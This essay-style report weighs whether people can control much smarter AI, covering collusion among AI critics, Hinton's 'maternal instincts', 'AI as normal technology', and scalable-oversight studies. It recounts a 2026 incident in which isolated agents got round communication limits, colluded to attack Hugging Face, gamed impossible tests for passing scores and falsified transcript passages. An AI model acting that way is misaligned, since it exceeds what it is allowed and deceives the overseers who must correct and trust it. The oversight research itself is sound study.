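The critics might also collude with the systems they are supposed to check. Drexler argues that collusion is easier when there are few participants, they have similar histories and goals, they can communicate freely, and they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. He would reverse these conditions by using many different systems, giving some of them the job of exposing others, and restricting their communication. He would also use fixed models that treat each question as new, so they couldn't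 build on past dealings. A plot that needed every system's cooperation would then fail if a single one exposed it.

The attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unplanned test of some of these ideas. OpenAI had tried to isolate about 1,200 agents during an evaluation, but they found a way to communicate, and METR's investigation found that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI realized what had happened only afterwards. The incident doesn't refute Drexler, because the agents had similar origins and could talk to each other, two of the conditions he warned about. But it shows that a leading company can try to restrict communication between agents and fail. It also shows that agents that stay out of a plot don't necessarily expose it, so somebody has to give them that job and listen to their reports.

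This kind of mutual checking could still work with a large gap between people and AI if the gaps among the AI systems stayed small. It would be much less useful if one system were far ahead of all the others, because the critics, like people, would be far behind it.

### Making the machine care

Hinton rejects the idea that people could keep a superintelligence submissive. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" instead (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). According to Entrepreneur, he said, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." His model is a baby's control over its mother, the only case he knows of in which the less intelligent party is in charge. The baby can't outwit or overpower her, but she responds to its cries because she cares about it.

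Hinton was still making the case in 2026. TechCentral.ie (2026) mentions a Canadian radio segment from that February and quotes him as saying that people need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". LeCun pictures AI as a staff of assistants, which is almost the opposite of Hinton's view, although both expect people to remain safe.

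A system that could change itself might remove a guardrail that got in its way, but Hinton argues that most caring systems would want to keep their maternal instinct because they wouldn't want people to die. A machine's resistance to having its goals changed is dangerous when those goals are bad, but it would protect people if the machine cared about them. A wider gap in intelligence would also make such a system better at looking after people. If developers could create this kind of care, it would work better than any of the other proposals when the gap is very large.

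Hinton said he didn't know how, technically, to build an AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her child, though he thought researchers should work on it. Evolution produced maternal care over a very long time, and some mothers still neglect or harm their children. Developers who reward a model for caring answers may get a model that cares, or one that has only learned what caring answers sound like. The two would behave alike in tests but could behave very differently once people had no power over them. Hinton's plan therefore requires developers to succeed before AI becomes far smarter than people, without a reliable way to tell whether they have.

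The word "care" also leaves open what the machine would do. A mother looks after a few children and often overrules them for their own good. An AI would have to care for billions of adults who want incompatible things and don't want to be overruled. People also wouldn't be managing it in the sense of setting its goals, checking its work and switching it off when they chose. They would be much like Masayoshi Son's goldfish. The important difference is that Hinton wants people to make sure in advance that the owner will be kind, while Son expects it.

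### Directing people who know more

The most familiar reason for optimism is that people already direct others who are more expert than they are. Voters choose governments without being able to draft a budget, company boards oversee engineers whose work they couldn't do, and presidents give orders to generals who know far more about war. In each case, the less expert party sets the goals and leaves much of the method to others. Salim (2024) similarly argues in *What is AI superintelligence?* that an AI system can be highly automated and still leave people with a high level of control.

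This works partly because knowledge of any subject is spread among many people. A president who distrusts one general can consult another, who has a separate career and often has reasons to disagree with the first. Experts also depend on everyone else. A surgeon needs nurses, electricity and a salary, and patients can sue her. She can't copy herself or work a thousand times as fast as a court. She probably also wants many of the things her patients want, and they have practiced reading human motives all their lives.

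The arrangement sometimes fails even with these advantages. Generals have overthrown presidents who had the legal right to dismiss them. Enron's board approved the partnerships that helped the company hide its debts. In both cases the people in charge had formal authority but lacked something else they needed, such as loyal soldiers or a clear understanding of the accounts.

In a less comforting comparison, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are honest, some will say whatever pleases the child, and some plan to steal the company, but all of them can interview well. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses this analogy to explain the danger, but rejects the conclusion that people are doomed if powerful AI arrives before anyone has worked out how to align it. A child with honest advisers, outside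 auditors and the power to hire several managers would have a much better chance than one who had to choose alone.

People can reproduce some of these protections for AI. They can give systems narrow jobs, train them separately, set some to audit others, and keep the right to replace them. Governments would need capable AI of their own to do this. *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a labour department whose AI audits companies' hiring algorithms, and contrasts it with financial regulators using spreadsheets against AI systems that collude. An expert's need for wages, fear of prison and ordinary human sympathies are harder to reproduce.

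If the gap in intelligence is very large, a second opinion may be the most important protection. A president can follow a debate between two generals well enough to notice when one avoids a question. If people couldn't follow a debate between two superintelligent advisers, they would have to judge the advisers by their records, and a good record in small matters might not predict honesty in a decision that could end human control. They would also need at least two advisers of similar ability that were developed independently, and a company with a large lead over its rivals would have little commercial reason to provide them.

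## The view that intelligence alone does not bring power

A president can dismiss a general who knows far more about war, because soldiers, courts and voters accept the president's authority. Some writers argue from such cases that intelligence is only one source of power, so a machine could be much smarter than people and still be unable to stop them from correcting it.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person he was talking to replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realized that he had defined power. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Richard Trevithick,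 who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Presidents can act on a vast scale because millions of people consider their governments legitimate and cooperate with them.

These examples show that great intelligence isn't enough to bring power, but they don't show that it contributes little. One reader made this point by asking Patel whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Patel also compares only humans with each other, so his examples are weak evidence about the effect of a much larger gap in intelligence. He expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, which would still leave people with less power.

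### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this view at length in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning about advanced AI.

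Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" conflates capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Two companies might use the same model, for example. One lets it draft emails that an employee reads before sending, while the other gives it a bank account and permission to sign contracts. The model is equally capable in both companies and would score the same on any intelligence test, but it has far more power in the second. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that intelligence is a useful measure of threat. They also doubt that anyone can rank different species on a single scale of intelligence, but even a perfect ranking would leave out what a system has permission to do.

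*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, describes a chain that leads from capability to power and from power to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence think capability leads to power almost automatically, so they concentrate on keeping control of systems that are already powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions, incentives and regulation to stop capability from leading to power.

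*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI had tried to isolate them, which counts against this claim. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that the risks of AI arise when companies deploy it, not when they develop it, but the attack began during an evaluation. They could answer that an agent counts as deployed once it can reach other companies' computers. By that definition, companies would have to restrict their models well before they had a product to sell.

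### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if its capabilities grow quickly. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides based on the essay, divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. People begin to use the products, and finally organizations, laws and habits change to suit them.

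Each stage is slow for a different reason. A model that succeeds most of the time may still be too unreliable to sell. Users need time to learn what a product does well. The last stage can be the slowest because many people have to change together. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they reorganized production around many small motors. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, though the drawbacks are obvious.

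The slides report that about 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming that people produce about 25% more per hour when they work with AI. Narayanan recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect demand for radiologists to grow for decades.

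Narayanan and Kapoor are suspicious of claims that people are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Most American doctors reported using AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. These figures are old, and they measure the use of systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

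A better argument for fast adoption than user counts, explained in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is that advanced systems could learn on the job, adapt to each organization and solve the problems that delay their own use. Unlike earlier technologies such as the electric motor, an AI might be able to redesign a factory. But an AI that could redesign a hospital on paper would still need doctors, insurers and regulators to accept the design.

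Productivity figures don't yet settle the question. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which a new technology at first brings little measurable benefit because companies spend time and money reorganizing, and the gains appear later. Early figures would therefore look much the same whether the gains were still to come or the technology was never going to matter much.

The later updates mostly extend the same argument. In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that no threshold of capability would lead to sudden impacts, so they don't regard AGI as a milestone. In February 2026 they published work on measuring the gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably. That same month, they and Justin Curl argued that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. Lawyers compete with one another, so if both sides in a lawsuit can produce ten times as many documents, neither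 gains an advantage and the client may save nothing.

They also warned readers not to find their thesis more convincing because GPT-5 was disappointing, or less convincing because of the next breakthrough. That is consistent with their position. They never predicted that progress in AI would stop, so its recent successes in mathematics don't refute them. This also makes the thesis hard to test in the short run. In a footnote, they conceded that all of it might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

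### Knowledge that has to come from experiments

In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) starts from Amodei's picture of AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The United States once assembled something like this at Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr, Richard Feynman and others designed the atomic bomb. But Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been made without scientists, but that scientists alone could not have made it.

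Neither part could have produced a bomb alone, so their shares of the cost don't show how much each mattered. The example shows that a brilliant plan may need an enormous physical effort, and that whoever controls the plants can stop the work.

Mukunda adds that intelligence is most useful where feedback is fast and clear, as it is in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting. A treatment for cancer has to work in living bodies, which can take years to respond. If a trial must follow its patients for five years to find out whether they live longer, a researcher who thinks 100 times as fast will still wait five years for the result. She could choose better drugs to test, but if one drug in ten now succeeds, perfect choices would make the same number of trials only ten times as productive. She could also run more trials at once, but that takes more patients, clinics and money.

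AI could replace some experiments with simulations, but someone has to check a simulation against reality before doctors can rely on it. Amodei himself has written that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. A stronger objection to Mukunda's view is that many experiments don't take years. For example, a system that can try an attack on a computer network learns within seconds whether it worked.

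Mukunda also argues that knowledge becomes harder to extend as people learn more. The physicist Paul Dirac said in 1975 that in the early days of quantum mechanics "any second-rate physicist" could do first-rate work, while first-rate physicists now struggled to do second-rate work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

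The chip figures support the claim that each researcher achieves less, but they also show an industry that kept doubling density by hiring more researchers. AI makes that response cheaper, because a company can run more copies of a model without waiting for anyone to be born and educated. Mukunda is right that new knowledge gets more expensive. Whether progress slows depends on how fast the supply of artificial researchers grows and whether laboratories can keep up with them. (Limits on improving AI itself are a separate matter.)

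### Chance and chaos

Some questions can't be answered reliably, however intelligent the person answering. If all the evidence available before an election gives one candidate a 60% chance, even the best possible forecaster who picks that candidate has a 40% chance of being wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "irreducible error". They think that people are already close to the limit in many important tasks, and that chess, where a machine can win by calculating more, is unusual. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

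Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution had no reason to give people the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant people using polls, statistics and computers, and that better AI will improve human teams too. This is a fair answer about what people can achieve with AI, but it doesn't help if the AI they rely on is also the one they are trying to control.

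François Chollet takes a related view of intelligence as a whole. In remarks quoted by the economics newsletter Noahpinion, he compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. A ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. Chollet concedes that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but argues that people can get most of these from external tools.

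Chaos sets a more precise limit. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a large error about the future, even if no chance is involved. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. After *t* days it will be

e(*t*) = e(0) × 2^(*t*/2)

where e(0) is the error in the first measurements. The forecast becomes useless when e(*t*) reaches some maximum *L*, which happens after

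*t* = 2 × log₂(*L*/e(0)) days

Measurements 100 times better reduce the initial error, e(0), to a hundredth, which extends the forecast by 2 × log₂(100), or about 13 days, whatever the original error was. Measurements 10,000 times better extend it by only about 27 days. Extending it by a year would require measurements about 10^55 times better.

More intelligence wouldn't by itself produce the measurements that weather forecasts need. It could produce a better model of the weather, which helps a lot when the model is the main source of error. This is one reason AI has improved real forecasts. But once the model is good, the remaining error comes from missing measurements.

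A system can sometimes influence events without long forecasts, however. Mukunda tells how the Wright brothers beat Samuel Langley, who had far more money and an engine four times as powerful. Langley tried to design an aircraft that would be stable by itself. The Wrights built bicycles and knew that a rider stays upright by making constant small corrections, so they built an aircraft that a pilot could correct in the same way. An AI could likewise steer a company or a political campaign by watching what happened and adjusting its plan every hour. Chaos would prevent it from writing a secret ten-year plan that had to work exactly, but not from responding faster than its opponents. It would need a steady supply of information and some way to act, and people may be able to cut off both.

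### Problems that grow faster than computers

A third kind of limit comes from problems that take exponentially more work to solve as they grow. Checking every combination of *n* yes-or-no decisions means checking 2^*n* combinations, so each added decision doubles the work. A machine that checks 100 times as many combinations in the same time can handle fewer than seven more decisions, and one that checks 10,000 times as many can handle about 13 more.

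Encryption relies on such growth. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. A machine 10,000 times faster would still need about a billion years.

These calculations assume that no method is better than trying every possibility. For many problems nobody has proved this, and cleverness consists largely of finding shortcuts. In the travelling salesman problem the number of routes grows even faster, yet in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points, and proved it was the shortest, without examining every route. A good route is also usually enough, and it is far easier to find than the best one.

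An opponent can often avoid the hard problem. A hacker who wants to read encrypted messages can trick an employee into giving up a password, or exploit a mistake in the software that handles the key. Exponential growth therefore protects only against attacks that require solving the hard problem, and a superintelligence would probably try something else.

*The Power of Intelligence* points out that a limit on a mind with unlimited thinking ability also applies to any lesser mind. People can therefore rely on such limits without deciding whether a system is 100 or 10,000 times smarter. But the limits apply to people too. If no mind can predict next month's weather, a machine has no advantage over people there, though it may still have a large one in the many contests where neither side is near the limit.

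### Dangerous tools without superintelligence

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, also focuses on more than the machine's mind. He calls the part of a system that thinks the central system, and everything it uses to affect the world, such as weapons, laboratories and communications, its peripheral systems. A superintelligence without peripheral systems could do nothing. Joseph Stalin wasn't superintelligent, but he was responsible for the deaths of a million people in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the Soviet security services. Sotos notes that Stalin couldn't have done this with the same brain in Switzerland.

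Sotos thinks much of the risk comes from "savants", his term for narrow software that is far better than people in only one or a few fields. A person with bad intentions can supply the goals and general knowledge that a savant lacks. Sotos worries most about biotechnology. He argues that powerful narrow tools in that field will arrive before a superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to be good at biotechnology along with everything else.

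He supports this with a model in which *N* people could each destroy civilization and each has a chance *P* of doing so in any year. The median time civilization survives is then

ln(0.5) / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*))

With 3,000 such people, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the median time is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than one of these people would shorten it by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and adding one more shortens it by less than seven hours.

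The small figures follow from the assumption that the machine is about as dangerous as one person, which is the point people dispute. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance of destroying civilization each year, which he equates to adding 50,000 people. Putting that machine into his first example reduces the median from 231 years to about 13. His model therefore gives a good reason to protect laboratories and weapons, whoever might misuse them, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is unimportant.

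Sotos's stronger point is that carrying out a plan can take time. Even a machine that devised a perfect plan within minutes might have to build something that doesn't exist yet, such as transmitters every 1,000 feet across the world, and people would have a chance to notice and intervene while it did. They would have much less time if the plan needed only computers that were already running.

A July 2026 essay against superintelligence panic in Persuasion, an online magazine, argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, the essay says, but others could use the same AI to develop vaccines. It also argues that intelligence, like beauty or virtue, is a matter of judgment that nobody can measure objectively. That is a good objection to "1,000 times smarter", but a system can be dangerous even if its intelligence can't be measured.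 The vaccine example also leaves out the limits that Mukunda describes. A virus copies itself, while people have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, so physical bottlenecks can slow the defence more than the attack.

### How intelligence could still become power

People are physically weaker than gorillas but have power over them because of what people can think of. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by arguing that human power depends more on accumulated knowledge and tools than on biology. People had essentially modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they built cities. But no other species accumulated such knowledge, and an AI wouldn't have to repeat the process. Its training gives it much of what people have written down, and one copy can pass on what it learns to the others.

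An AI's ability to copy itself also weakens Patel's argument that power comes from cooperation. A reader replied to him that a single AI is already a collective, since it can make copies and transfer memories. Such an AI could supply many of its own workers, though it would still need people or robots for physical work and people's consent for anything that depends on legitimacy.

An AI might obtain that consent by persuasion. Sotos counts words as a peripheral system, and cites Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*, which helped to start the American Revolution. Stalin, a cobbler's son, came to control the security services by writing, arguing, making alliances and appointing people who owed him their jobs. Cases of power without brilliance are therefore less comforting than they seem, because they show how much power someone can gain through ordinary social skill. Persuasion and hacking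 both need little hardware beyond what a model already runs on.

People would often give an AI power, so it wouldn't have to take it. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge, so a company that builds AI has already given one an important part in its own work. According to dkalish, critics of slow adoption expect the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to overcome the obstacles. The average rate of adoption may also be the wrong measure, because a system could have very little influence over hospitals and law firms and still become dangerous through its access to a few AI laboratories, banks or power companies.

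Small advantages can also compound. Suppose an automated company is only 10% better than its rivals at each of ten activities, such as design, purchasing and advertising, and that the gains multiply. It will then do 2.6 times as well overall (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6), although it doesn't look superhuman at any single activity. If it reinvests the proceeds, the gap will widen.

Noahpinion gives reasons to expect such advantages even if Chollet is right that intelligence has a ceiling. AI can watch every worker and sensor in a factory and learn the thousands of small tricks that no employee could list. Nobody at the German company Zeiss, for example, knows everything that goes into making its mirrors, which are so smooth that one the size of Germany would have no bump higher than a millimetre. AI might also exploit patterns too complicated for a person to grasp, as language models do with grammar. Noahpinion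 offers this as hope for productivity, but a company or machine with these abilities would also gain power, even if it were not much smarter than the people it competed with.

### What would favour each side

Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions are the easiest part of the dispute to test. Researchers could give AI systems and teams of trained forecasters the same information about hundreds of political events, and let the teams use simple software. If the AI systems were far more accurate year after year, human forecasters would not be close to the limit of accuracy. If the two remained about equally accurate while AI improved greatly at mathematics and coding, the idea of irreducible error would be much more plausible.

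AI has raised charitable donations far more effectively than professional canvassers, which already counts somewhat against the persuasion prediction. But giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests. The evidence would be stronger if AI often talked people into revealing passwords or approving payments despite their training to refuse, and did so much more often than skilled human fraudsters.

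The fast view of adoption would gain support if hospitals, courts and manufacturers began to reorganize within months of a new model's release and productivity then rose across the economy. A decade of much better models with only ordinary productivity growth would support the slow view. A few flat years wouldn't be enough, because the J-curve predicts those too.

The most direct test of whether capability brings power would be to give successively more capable models the same permissions, put them behind the same well-maintained restrictions with no real targets within reach, and record how much access each one gained beyond its permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect good restrictions to keep working, while their critics would expect each model to gain more access than the last. The escapes of 2026 favour the critics so far, but some of those test environments were badly configured,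 so the incidents are better evidence about careless restrictions than about the best ones people could build.

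## Whether a weaker supervisor can check a stronger system

Restrictions limit what a system can reach, but people who want to use its work also have to judge it. Nobody can yet measure how well people would judge the work of a system far more capable than any person. Since 2023, researchers have instead asked a small model, or a person who lacks vital information, to supervise a stronger model on questions whose answers the researchers already know. The researchers can then count the supervisor's mistakes and vary the size of its disadvantage.

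### Learning from a teacher who makes mistakes

AI companies train models to behave well largely by having people rate their answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, tested what happens when the teacher is much weaker than the model it teaches. For each task they followed the same steps:

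1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

They then calculated how much of the gap the larger model had recovered:

(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

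Here *W* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *S* is the accuracy of the student it taught, and *C* is the accuracy of the copy taught by the perfect teacher. If these are 60%, 70% and 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that merely imitated its teacher would recover none of it. Training the largest model took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

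The results varied greatly by task. On 22 language tests, on subjects such as common sense and ethics, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was only as good as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the gap was small but almost nothing when their teachers were the weakest. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. That is the most worrying result, because companies use such predictions to train models to behave as people want.

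A student model can outdo its teacher because it has already learned a great deal. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets a fifth of them wrong. A large model trained on those labels may work out what the task is and do it correctly. But it may also learn to predict its teacher's labels, errors included. Burns and colleagues saw this happen when the gap between the two models was large. On the ChatGPT task, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during training.

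Burns and colleagues reduced the problem on the language tests by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when its teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method didn't work on every task, and relying on it with a superhuman system would be risky. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could confirm that the student was usually right to overrule its teacher. People supervising a system far beyond them would often lack those answers, so they couldn't tell a justified disagreement from a dangerous one.

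The study also tested a small chain of supervisors, in which the smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. On chess puzzles, this worked better than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. It helped only slightly on the language tests and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, so they could copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2's. GPT-4's training data also included plenty of human writing about the kinds of task in the tests, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work. And none of the students had a reason to mislead its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper,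 concludes that the main limits come from the weak model and from what the training rewards. If so, a more capable student won't make up for a poor supervisor.

### Letting two models argue

A supervisor who can't judge an answer alone may do better after hearing two models debate it. Each model defends a different answer and attacks the other's, and the supervisor chooses between the two answers. The method depends on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

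*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. Debaters who had read the story argued for three rounds before a judge who hadn't. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

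| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story got 92.5% right, so debate recovered about 62% of the gap for model judges. People who could read the story would have got at least 89% right. For human judges, debate recovered at least 70% of the gap and perhaps nearly all of it.

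Khan and colleagues also found that the model judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when the single adviser was. Being more persuasive helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent, whereas an adviser with no opponent could use the same skill to convince the judge of a wrong answer. The debate result is encouraging because AI already persuades people better than human experts do. The adviser result is a reason not to rely on one very capable adviser, which is how most people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge with a single adviser.

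The judges in this experiment lacked information but would have understood the story if they had read it. The debaters could quote from it, and software marked each quotation that matched the text, so judges could rely on some facts without trusting either side. A supervisor facing a superintelligence might have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) extended the comparison between debate and a single adviser to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat the single adviser on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. But an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat, and a mostly honest one would be much more useful.

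Research in 2026 suggests that the oversight method that works best across a small gap in ability may be the wrong choice for a large one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models advising a judge work through their disagreement together, step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from a single pair of advisers, so the pattern may not hold for others. Cooperation would be a poor safeguard if both advisers tried to mislead the judge.

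Most of these experiments use weak models in place of human supervisors, who may behave differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured what each judge knew about a topic beforehand and used the same debater throughout, so that only the judges differed. Debate led people to correct their judgments, but not the weaker models. Experiments with model judges may therefore underestimate what people can do, at least as long as people can still follow the arguments.

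### How success falls as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to turn the relationship between the gap and the chance of success into a formula. Max Tegmark was one of the authors. They had language models play four games that each pit a supervisor against a system trying to get past it:

- finding the hidden traitor in a group
- judging a debate
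- spotting a deliberate flaw in a program
- monitoring an AI in a role-played story about an AI company

Each model received two Elo ratings, like those of chess players, one for how well it played the supervisor and another for how well it played the system. A supervisor rated 400 points below the system has about a 9% chance of winning. The next step was to relate these ratings to general ability, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. If *g* is a model's general rating, its rating in a particular game is

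- *E*₁, when *g* is below *g*₁
- *E*₁ + *α* × (*g* − *g*₁), when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E*₂, when *g* is above *g*₂

Below *g*₁ the model is too weak to play, and above *g*₂ it plays as well as possible. Between the two, *α* is the number of points it gains in the game for each extra point of general ability.

The supervisor and the system can have different values of *α*, and the difference determines whether greater general ability favours one side. In the debate game, better models were better judges but no better at winning the judge over as debaters. The same was true in the role-played story. In the game with the hidden traitor, both sides improved, but the supervisors improved faster. In the game with flawed programs, the system's side improved faster because stronger models more often produced a program that worked as the game required, not because they hid the flaws better.

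Engels and colleagues used these lines to estimate the chance of successful supervision when the system is 400 points ahead in general ability, a gap at which people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answers about ten to one. The supervisor could use a chain of intermediate models if that improved its chances. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the hidden traitor, 10.0% for flawed programs and 9.4% for the role-played story. Debate's estimate is far higher only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a supervisor that acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

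These chances are very low for a safety method. For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention a US requirement that the fatality rate for aircraft stay below 1 in 100,000 per hour. The chances generally fell further as the system's lead grew.

The same ratings show when a chain of supervisors helps. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to both sides' ratings in the game, and the game gives a supervisor a 300-point advantage over an equally capable system. If the system is 400 points ahead in general ability, a single check succeeds 36% of the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two checks succeeds 64% of the time, so both succeed 41% of the time. With three intermediate models, the figure falls to 33% because all four checks must succeed. If the system is 800 points ahead, the best possible chain succeeds only 17% of the time.

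Suppose instead that the game favours the system by 100 points. A single check across the 400-point gap then succeeds about 5% of the time, and two checks across smaller gaps both succeed only about 2% of the time. Small steps therefore help only when a supervisor has a good chance against a system about as capable as itself. Finding or designing tasks where this is true may matter more than adding checks.

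The study is evidence that a wider gap makes supervision harder, by an amount that depends on the task, but its percentages aren't reliable forecasts for superintelligence. The models were following instructions to act as opponents, the games were much simpler than real supervision, and the calculation treats the steps of a chain as independent. It also assumes that the lines keep rising at the same rate for systems far beyond any that Engels and colleagues tested. The lines can't give a result for a system "100 times smarter" because ratings of this kind have no true zero.

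### A proof that nobody has to understand

A weaker supervisor can check a formal proof however much stronger the system that wrote it is, because the checking program only has to confirm that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a permitted rule. For example, if earlier steps establish that every multiple of six is even and that 18 is a multiple of six, the program accepts the conclusion that 18 is even.

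A longer proof takes more time to check but no more insight, so small programs could confirm the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis even though nobody had read its 17 million lines. People still have to trust the programs and make sure the theorem is stated as they intended, but both tasks are about as hard whether the proof comes from a student or a superintelligence.

A proof can't settle whether a real-world plan is safe. Suppose a system proposes a plan to shorten hospital waiting times. People could state one of its aims exactly, such as an average wait below 30 days. But whether the plan will achieve this depends on how patients, doctors and managers behave, and no set of axioms describes their behavior. A proof could show only that the plan works in a simplified model of the hospital.

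The plan could also meet the target in a way nobody wanted, for example by turning away patients who need the most complicated treatment. Officials could add a condition that forbids this, but the next plan might discharge people too early. A plan is safe only if it avoids every serious harm, including those nobody thought to list, so people have to recognize harm when they see it.

Supervisors can still use proofs for parts of a plan. Engineers could require a proof that a drug pump's software never commands more than a certain dose, regardless of who or what wrote it. The more of a system's work people can check by proof, the less they have to rely on their own judgment of it. The proof would not cover decisions about which patients to treat first, or whether to trust the system with the hospital at all.

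### What supervisors caught and missed in 2026

AI companies can't prove that an agent's work is safe, so they monitor what it does and read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Events in 2026 tested this supervision on systems that are not far above human level in most respects.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the July attack on Hugging Face. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of an error in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Some recognized that attacking another company was outside their task but joined in regardless. The investigators could tell this because the agents' reasoning was still readable.

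However, they had far too much to read. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated also contained small passages that the agents had falsified. Human supervisors therefore already depend on AI to check AI, and they can't assume every record is accurate. The difficulty here came more from the number of agents and the amount they wrote than from ideas too hard for a person to follow. A much smarter system would probably also produce ideas that people couldn't follow. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

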